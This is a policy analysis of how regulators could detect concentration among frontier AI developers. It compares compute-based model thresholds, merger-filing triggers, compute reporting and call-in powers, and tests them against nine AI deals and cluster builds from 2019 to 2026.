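EU lawmakers chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones then available. The European Commission estimated that training a model at that level cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were doing so. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold was about half the compute of the largest known training run.

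Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest current models took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, the EU threshold is now less than 1% of the largest run. Keeping the threshold at half of the largest run would have meant raising it to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

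Cheaper hardware also makes a compute threshold easier to reach. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a developer can reach 10^25 FLOP for less than half of what it cost two years earlier. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If all of it were used to train one model at 35% utilisation, the training run would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over five hours.

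In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". Developers need time to plan, which is a reason not to change the threshold often.

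Raising the threshold tenfold to 10^26, the level in the American laws, would remove most of the false alarms, but it could also miss some of the leaders. In mid-2025, only two of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. The list has no figure for o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and either might have been below the threshold. Training runs are larger today, so the risk of missing a leader is smaller, but it would rise again if a leading developer found a more efficient training method.

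Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run. Epoch AI counts how many notable models each year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The historical median is three. If the trend continues, about 11 models will meet that threshold in 2030, while over 200 will exceed 10^26 FLOP. A relative threshold would keep the number of notifications manageable and the focus on the frontier. But no developer knows how much compute its competitors have used, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and announce a new threshold each year, as the FTC does for merger values.

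### When compute is a poor guide to capability

Training compute and test scores are related closely enough that Epoch AI can estimate one from the other, but there are many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was unusually large when OpenAI released it in February 2025, but Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter Transformer that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

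GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Each earlier GPT model had used about 100 times as much as the one before. OpenAI lacked the chips to continue at that pace and had found that reinforcement learning could improve its models with less compute. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training rewards successful attempts. Since the first of these "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, their best scores on Epoch AI's combined capability index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for other models.

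The EU and California both count reinforcement learning towards their compute thresholds, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving work there from pretraining. Public estimates of training compute account for reinforcement learning less well. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1 and o3, because reasoning models score higher than their training compute would suggest.

Neither law counts the compute used to run a finished model. A reasoning model usually does better on a hard problem if it can work on it for longer, and a company with many chips can run thousands of copies at once. Two companies with identical models could therefore have very different capabilities if one has more hardware, and a threshold based on training compute would not show the difference.

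Developers could also avoid a threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The EU partly prevents this by counting the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used for distillation, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The rule is simple to apply when a developer distils its own model, but a developer that trains on answers collected from a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used.

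Some developers also build highly capable models with little compute. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP includes none from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose reasoning model R1 shook technology share prices in January 2025. The Commission could have used its power to designate such a model. It has also left open using standard capability tests alongside compute in future, at least to decide which models count as general-purpose. Tests would measure capability more directly, but developers can run them only after training the model, so notification would come later.

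When compute thresholds are used to detect concentration, false alarms do less harm than misses. A company that reports a minor model spends some staff time on paperwork and, under the EU rules, has to assess the model's risks. If a regulator misses a leading developer, its picture of the frontier is wrong.

### Owners and partners do not appear

The EU's notification identifies the developer and its model. Article 52 does not require the developer to disclose who owns it, which companies lend it money or where it rents its chips. The omission makes sense in a law about model safety, but it makes the notifications less useful for tracking concentration.

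Suppose seven independent developers have each notified the Commission of one model. If one of them buys another, the Commission's list still has seven models. The purchase doesn't trigger a notification because it doesn't change any model's training compute. A cloud company also doesn't trigger one by taking a large stake in a developer, hiring its founders or becoming its only supplier. The list would eventually change if the buyer stopped training the acquired company's models, but by then the two companies' teams would have merged.

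The 2023 US order required slightly more, since developers had to report who owned and possessed a model's weights. But a cloud company can have great influence over a developer even when the developer legally owns all its models' weights.

A model notification can still help officials study ownership, because it identifies young companies with no sales or deals. Officials can then look up those companies' investors. New York's register of large developers would be a natural place to ask about owners and major suppliers, though it will leave out companies below the revenue threshold.

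### Reporting clusters and shares of compute

A duty to report computing capacity would cover the internal growth that deal filings miss. The 2023 order required this only for large clusters, which are already the easiest computing capacity for outsiders to observe. Epoch AI tracks the construction of AI data centres through satellite images and building permits, and its database of computing clusters has more than 500 entries. Mandatory reports would be more accurate but would seldom reveal an unknown large site. A single-site threshold would also miss a developer that trains one model across several smaller sites, although this is less efficient.

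It is much harder to see who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google and Meta split theirs between AI laboratories and advertising systems, and Google also rents some to cloud customers. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
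| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI arm | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first four is uncertain. A few numbers from each company would settle it.

Such reports would also record transfers of capacity that involve no merger. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the five laboratories in the table were the whole market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the measure of concentration that Italy's competition authority uses, would be about 2,220. Moving Colossus 1's capacity from SpaceX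 to Anthropic would raise the index by about 140 points. This rough figure rests on uncertain estimates, but it is close to the 150 points at which the Italian authority starts to take an interest in a merger. The rental contract required no merger filing and changed no model's training compute.

Shares of world compute would show whether the leaders are increasing their lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five laboratories together probably used less than half. But OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the rest. If two companies with a combined 20% share grew a third faster than the world total each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, because chip production may not grow fast enough.

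To calculate a developer's share of computing power, regulators would need to know both how much the developer uses and the total. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 14% of the low estimate and 11% of the high one. Chip makers and cloud companies could supply the total, and cloud companies could also report their largest customers, which would let officials check what developers told them.

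The law would also have to define what counts as a developer's compute use. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own chips for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that including this compute would add roughly 25% to each developer's total. A regulator interested in market power might count it because the developers share in the revenue, while one interested in who could train the next model would leave it out because the developers do not control the chips.

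Reports on total compute would cover much that reports on individual models leave out. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs. About half of its total compute in 2025 went to running models for users. A developer could therefore greatly expand its research without any single model passing a new threshold.

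The burden would probably be small, because only a few very large companies would have to report, and they already keep these records to pay their bills. The information is commercially sensitive, so companies would want strict confidentiality. The reports would also have to be frequent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so a yearly report could be badly out of date within months.

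## The same AI deals under each trigger

Regulators cannot tell who owns the developers from a list of large models, or who is building the largest data centre from a merger filing. The table below applies every kind of trigger to nine cases to see how far the triggers fill each other's gaps. Eight are deals made between 2019 and 2026, and the ninth is a developer that builds a much larger computing cluster without buying another company.

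One law, or in the last case two, stands for each kind of trigger:

- Turnover: the EU's merger thresholds.
- Transaction value: Germany's €400 million test, with its condition of significant activity in Germany.
- Buyer identity: the EU's duty on gatekeepers to report acquisitions.
- AI sector: the UK's duty to file before taking more than 25% of a company that does listed AI work.
- Compute: the EU's duty to notify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
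- Call-in: the British and Italian powers.

The table applies the rules of December 2026 to each deal as it stood when the companies made it, so it assesses Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as it stood in 2019. "Caught" means someone would have to report the deal or, for call-in powers, an authority could review it. "Uncertain" means the answer depends on an unpublished fact or a legal question that no authority has settled.

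| Case | Turnover | Transaction value | Buyer identity | AI sector | Compute | Call-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Missed: no control, no sales | Missed: no activity in Germany in 2019 | Missed: no control | Missed: no UK business in 2019 | Missed: models far too small | Missed: no UK business in 2019 |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Missed: too few sales | Missed: too little activity in Germany | Caught: the Commission saw a merger | Missed: no shares bought | Missed: notice omits staff and licences | Caught: UK review |
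| Amazon and Anthropic | Missed: no control | Uncertain: Amazon's influence | Missed: no control | Missed: stake below 25% | Missed: notice omits investors | Uncertain: Amazon's influence |
| Google and Character.AI | Missed: too few sales | Uncertain: may not be a merger | Uncertain: may not be a merger | Missed: no shares bought | Missed: notice omits staff and licences | Uncertain: may not be a merger |
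| Nvidia and Run:ai | Missed: too few sales | Missed: too little activity in Germany | Missed: Nvidia is not a gatekeeper | Missed: managing chips is not a listed purpose | Missed: no large model | Caught: Italian call-in |
| Meta and Scale AI | Missed: no control | Uncertain: Scale's activity in Germany | Missed: no control | Uncertain: Scale's work in the UK | Missed: notice omits investors | Uncertain: Scale's UK business |
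| Nvidia and Groq | Missed: no customer contracts bought | Uncertain: may not be a merger | Missed: Nvidia is not a gatekeeper | Missed: no shares bought | Missed: notice omits staff and licences | Uncertain: may not be a merger |
| SpaceX and xAI | Missed: same controller before and after | Uncertain: may not strengthen the existing link enough | Missed: SpaceX is not a gatekeeper | Uncertain: xAI's work in the UK | Missed: no new model | Missed: same controller before and after |
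| A much larger cluster | Missed: no deal | Missed: no deal | Missed: no deal | Missed: no deal | Uncertain: only if it trains a large model for sale | Missed: no deal |
| **Number missed** | **9** | **4** | **7** | **7** | **8** | **3** |
| **Number uncertain** | **0** | **5** | **1** | **2** | **1** | **4** |

The turnover test misses all nine cases and the compute test misses eight. The value test and the call-in powers look best, but they also have the most uncertain cells. If every uncertain cell were a miss, the value test would miss all nine cases and the call-in powers would miss seven. An authority could certainly review only the Inflection and Run:ai deals, and Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI meets none of the triggers.

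The nine cases were chosen because they are well known and most of them fit merger law badly, so these counts are not miss rates for AI deals in general. The older triggers would catch far more in a table of ordinary takeovers. For example, SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, went through regulatory procedures before it closed, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026). The table also cannot include deals that nobody outside the companies has heard of.

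The American merger filing test, which starts with the deal's price, does little better on these cases. It misses the three hire-and-licence deals, the three investments that brought neither voting shares nor control (OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI), and the cluster. Run:ai was probably exempt as a foreign company with hardly any sales. SpaceX's purchase of xAI may have been exempt because the same man controlled both companies.

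### How Nvidia accounted for the Groq deal

Five of the 13 uncertain cells depend on whether hiring a team and licensing its technology counts as a merger. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that the company bought no shares, products or customer contracts from Groq. It paid $13 billion at closing, with another $4 billion due within a year.

Nvidia assigned $2.5 billion of this to the licensed technology and $14.4 billion to goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the identifiable assets. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and future development of the technology. About 85% of the price was therefore for things other than Groq's existing technology.

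Under its accounting policy, Nvidia records a deal as a purchase of assets if almost all the value lies in one asset or a group of similar assets. Otherwise it records a business combination, which is the kind of purchase that produces goodwill. So Nvidia treated the Groq deal as buying a business in its accounts, although its spokesperson said that it "did not acquire Groq". Both can be true, because accounting rules and merger law define an acquisition differently. But the accounts would help an authority that wanted to argue, as the UK's competition authority did over Inflection, that the team was a business in its own right.

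### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk's space company SpaceX acquired xAI, his AI developer, on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) puts SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion, almost 15 times what Nvidia paid in the Groq deal. xAI already owned the social network X, acquired in March 2025.

Patel (2026) explains in *The $1.25 Trillion Deal That Skipped the Line* that SpaceX acquired xAI by creating an empty subsidiary and merging it into xAI. The company survived under SpaceX's full ownership and kept its own debts and contracts. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares.

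The price and the size of the companies were far above the American thresholds. But the Hart-Scott-Rodino rules exempt a deal in which buyer and target are already "the same person", meaning the ultimate owner, who can be an individual, together with every company that owner controls. If Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, the deal would count as a transfer between his own companies.

FTC staff have read this exemption narrowly. The parent must hold at least 50% of a subsidiary's votes, so a contractual right to appoint half its directors is not enough. In one example they considered, a parent owned all of one company and was acquiring 54.3% of another. The parent had to file for that acquisition, but the second company could then buy the first without filing.

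The exemption therefore depends on whether Musk held at least half the votes in both companies. He did at SpaceX, where Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives his voting power as 85.1% before the company listed its shares. The companies have not published his share of xAI's votes, but SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), part of its prospectus, describes the two as "entities under common control", which suggests he had a majority at xAI too.

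Neither company has confirmed whether it filed, according to Patel. A much smaller deal did go through the system, because Tesla, Musk's car company, needed clearance to convert its xAI investment into SpaceX shares. FTC records from March 2026 list Tesla as the buyer, Musk as the seller and SpaceX as the company acquired, according to Munene's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance*. The FTC therefore received a filing for a small stake in the combined company but may not have received one for the combination itself.

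The EU result is more certain because EU law defines control as decisive influence, which Musk had over both companies, and does not require half the votes. A merger of SpaceX with Tesla would be different, since Musk owns only about 18% of Tesla. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*, expects that this merger would very likely need EU clearance, although SpaceX publishes no European sales figure.

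There is a good argument for the exemption. Merging two companies that the same person already controls removes no independent competitor, and the deal did not change the number of frontier developers. An authority that reviewed every reorganisation inside a corporate group would waste most of its time.

The deal still changed what xAI could afford. In 2025 the business that became SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in the same year, and in June 2026 SpaceX raised $75 billion by listing its shares. Before the deal, SpaceX's other shareholders could have objected if Musk had spent the company's money on xAI.

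The deal also joined a frontier developer to the company that has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit, starting as early as 2028. Patel says competitors might one day need SpaceX's infrastructure to keep up, but accepts that this is speculative and that courts are sceptical of blocking mergers over markets that do not exist yet. The American agencies can still challenge the deal under the Clayton Act, but this gets harder as SpaceX absorbs xAI and more of the public owns its shares.

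Securities law filled part of the gap. SpaceX's prospectus became public in May, more than three months after the deal, and contains most of these figures. Nvidia's accounts give similar information for Groq. But these disclosures are written for investors and come late, and a private company can avoid them for years.

### A developer that only builds

SpaceX's own data centres are a real example of the ninth case. It brought the first cluster at its Colossus site online in 122 days, by reusing an existing factory building, and the first at Colossus II in 91 days. The two sites have a combined capacity of one gigawatt, and SpaceX says an ordinary new data centre a tenth that size takes about two years. Its AI division spent $7.7 billion on capital projects in the first three months of 2026, about 60% of its total for 2025.

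None of this required a filing under any of the laws in the table. The EU's compute duty applies to models, so SpaceX would have to notify the Commission only if it trained a large model at the cluster and meant to sell it. The 2023 American order would have covered the site, because its threshold was 10^20 operations per second and Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, can perform about 3 × 10^20.

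If a company reports its capacity every three months and needs 91 days to build a cluster, officials might first hear of the cluster when it is already running. To prevent this, reports would have to include planned capacity, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

Building computing capacity can also give a developer influence over its competitors. Anthropic depends on SpaceX, a competitor, for part of its capacity and pays it $1.25 billion a month. Over a year, that is almost five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI division. Axios lists the payments among SpaceX's most promising sources of income.

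### What the triggers cost

The figures below, taken from the earlier sections, show how many reports each trigger produces, how much work each report takes, and how often officials act on one.

| Trigger | Cases a year | Work for companies | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU turnover | About 400 in the late 2010s | No estimate per filing | About 8% led to an in-depth investigation or intervention |
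| US price and size tests | 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025 | 37 hours a form, usually two forms a deal, and a fee of $35,000 or more | 2.1% received a second request |
| German transaction value | About 30 | €18,744 before fees | No known prohibition |
| EU gatekeeper reports | 36 in 2025 | No estimate, and no waiting period | No known review |
| UK sensitive sectors | 1,324 in the year to March 2026, of which AI was a modest part | No official estimate, and no fee | 4.4% called in, 0.7% ended in an order |
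| US compute test for Chinese AI, with related technologies | About 57 | About 100 hours for each deal checked | Unknown |
| EU compute test for models | Not published | No estimate | Not published |
| UK call-in | 902 deals screened, 14 called in, in the year to March 2026 | A voluntary five-page paper for most companies | 32% of called-in deals raised concerns over eight years |
| Italian call-in | 7 in 2024, including volunteers | A filing on demand | 3 of 7 led to an in-depth investigation in Italy |

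The last column combines events as different as an American second request, which demands documents, and a British order, which can block a sale. Call-in powers have the highest yields because officials pick the cases, and the figures exclude the work of screening the other deals. The security laws are meant to catch hostile buyers, not market power.

The figures in the cost column aren't measured the same way either. The American figures are in hours and leave out most outside lawyers' work, while the German figures are in euros and include it. Neither set covers delay. The filing fee for the largest American deals is $2.46 million, which probably matters more than the work of completing the form.

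Yield also moves for reasons unrelated to the trigger. A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* reports that the American agencies opened a preliminary investigation into 11.1% of reported deals on average from 2016 to 2025, but only 9.7% in 2025. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Annual HSR Report*, deals worth $1 billion or more made up 31.8% of filings in 2025, up from about 13.3% in 2019. Large deals are much more likely to draw scrutiny, so yield should have risen if the agencies had kept investigating deals of each size at the same rate.

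Nobody can fill in the table for AI alone, because no authority publishes how many of its filings concern AI developers, except for rough indications such as the "vast majority" of gatekeeper reports.

### A short notice for expensive deals

The German bill suggests a way to catch more deals with little extra burden. A company would send a short notice if the price were high and the target were active in the country or expected to be within about two years. This would probably add the Run:ai deal, since Nvidia could hardly argue that Run:ai's software would never reach German customers, and the Scale AI deal, because a 49% stake counts as a merger in Germany. Inflection is less certain because its chatbot, though available worldwide, was not growing, and a forecast would have had to account for the loss of almost the whole team.

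The German government expects 32 such cases a year. Across the EU, the Commission's staff estimated that a €1 billion threshold would bring about 300 extra filings. If each were a German-style short notice, they would cost companies about €1.9 million a year in total and take officials about 600 working days, the time of three people. That is much less than the burden the staff considered in 2021, when they costed only full filings.

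A buyer could stay below the price threshold by shifting money from the seller to the engineers' future pay, or by taking a stake too small to give it significant influence. The main objection is still uncertainty, because companies would have to forecast a target's business. The two-week notice only partly removes that uncertainty.

Early investments would still escape. So would the SpaceX and xAI combination if the law kept its exception for companies that already belong together.

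### Counting teams and licences as a deal

A law could require notification when one company pays another, or its owners, more than a set amount, licenses its technology, and hires its leaders or a large part of its staff within a year. The Character.AI, Groq and Inflection deals would then all need a filing, and no one would have to argue over whether Inflection's team counted as a business.

The six best-known deals of this kind ran from Inflection in March 2024 to Nvidia's planned Poolside deal in August 2026. With a price floor of around $100 million, there might be ten or fewer such deals a year in any one country, but this is a guess because no government has a list.

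Nvidia's accounts suggest a simpler test than counting the staff hired. A buyer could be required to notify a licence-and-hiring deal whenever it records the deal as a business combination. Buyers already have to decide how to record these deals, and auditors check their decisions. However, a company may not finalise the accounting until after closing, a private buyer's accounts may never become public, and an accountant could have good reasons to treat two similar deals differently. Used alongside a test based on price and staff, this test would catch a company that called a deal a licence in its merger analysis and a business combination in its accounts.

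Buyers could respond by hiring people without a licence, but the start-up could then sue over its code. They could also spread the hires over more than a year, but a team that arrives gradually over 18 months is worth less.

The most serious difficulty is that staff may leave during a waiting period, and the start-up would suffer most if the authority then blocked the deal. A duty to report without a duty to wait, as in the gatekeeper rules, would avoid this, but the team could then move before officials had read the report.

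### A standing report from frontier developers

A third design would replace the separate test for each deal with regular reports. Each frontier developer would list its acquisitions, large licences and group hires, its investors with more than a small stake and their special rights, and its current and planned compute.

This design adds more rows than any other. Google would report its Character.AI deal, Meta would report its Scale AI deal, and Anthropic would report Amazon's investment and private rights like Google's. xAI would report its new owner, and the ninth case would appear as a rise in planned capacity. The two Nvidia deals would appear only if the duty also covered the main suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Including those suppliers would also cover Microsoft as a buyer, so its Inflection deal and an investment like its 2019 one in OpenAI would appear too.

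Twenty companies reporting every quarter would send 80 reports a year. Even at 100 hours per report, that would take 8,000 hours a year, compared with about 142,000 hours for the existing American merger form. Most of these companies already collect the information for their accounts.

A developer could try to place a deal or a data centre in a sister company, so the reporting duty would have to cover every company under the same person's control. The American merger rules already use a suitable concept, the ultimate owner. That concept may have exempted the combination of SpaceX and xAI, but here it would make the other companies Musk controls reportable. It would not cover Tesla, which is building a chip plant and developing AI software with SpaceX, unless joint projects also counted.

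Regulators would then have a record of who owns and supplies every leading laboratory. A foreign intelligence service would want it, and so would a government inclined to reward friendly companies. A company could also fairly ask what the reports are for, because no merger authority can stop a developer from building a data centre. A legislature deciding whether to regulate compute would need this information, but that better justifies collecting it for a few years and then reviewing the duty than making the duty permanent.

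### Call-in as a backstop

Call-in powers are the only existing trigger in the table that caught more than one case. In a combined system, they would mainly be useful for deals that fall just outside the automatic rules, such as a cheap purchase of a ten-person laboratory. If they covered influence without control, as in the UK, they could also reach a minority stake whose terms turned out to give the investor influence. They would not help with the ninth case, and they would reach the SpaceX and xAI combination only if the law stopped requiring a merger to produce a new controller.

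The number is likely to be small, judging by the British and Italian figures above. Companies could escape review by keeping a deal quiet, unless the time limit starts only when the main facts are known, as in the UK.

The main complaint against these powers is that they are discretionary, as in Nvidia's pending case over Run:ai. Officials may also come under political pressure. Xu Chao notes that Groq's investors include 1789 Capital, where President Trump's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, and that analysts think this makes the Justice Department's inquiry more politically sensitive. There is no sign that it has affected the inquiry, but an automatic filing duty would at least not depend on officials being willing to ask for a filing.

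### Putting them together

The standing report and the call-in power work better together than alone. The report solves the authority's problem of finding deals. In return, the law could limit call-ins to deals by the reporting companies and to a short, fixed time after each report, so that buyers would know when their deals were safe from call-in. The UK does something like this for Google and Apple, with five working days and a 15% minimum stake. Adding licences and group hires, lowering the minimum stake and extending the duty to about 20 companies would bring all nine cases to an authority's notice, though it still could not review the cluster.

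That result makes the design look better than it is, because the nine cases involve famous companies and a list of famous companies is bound to do well on them. The list would miss an oil company, a sovereign wealth fund or a weapons maker that bought a promising laboratory. The short notice based on price covers those buyers, so it belongs in the combination even though it adds few rows to this table.

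The least burdensome useful step would be the standing report without a waiting period, because it takes about 6% of the hours that American merger forms take and reveals the most. Its value would depend on keeping the list of companies current. In 2019, a list based on compute would have left out OpenAI, so the report would have covered Microsoft's investment only if Microsoft was already on the list.
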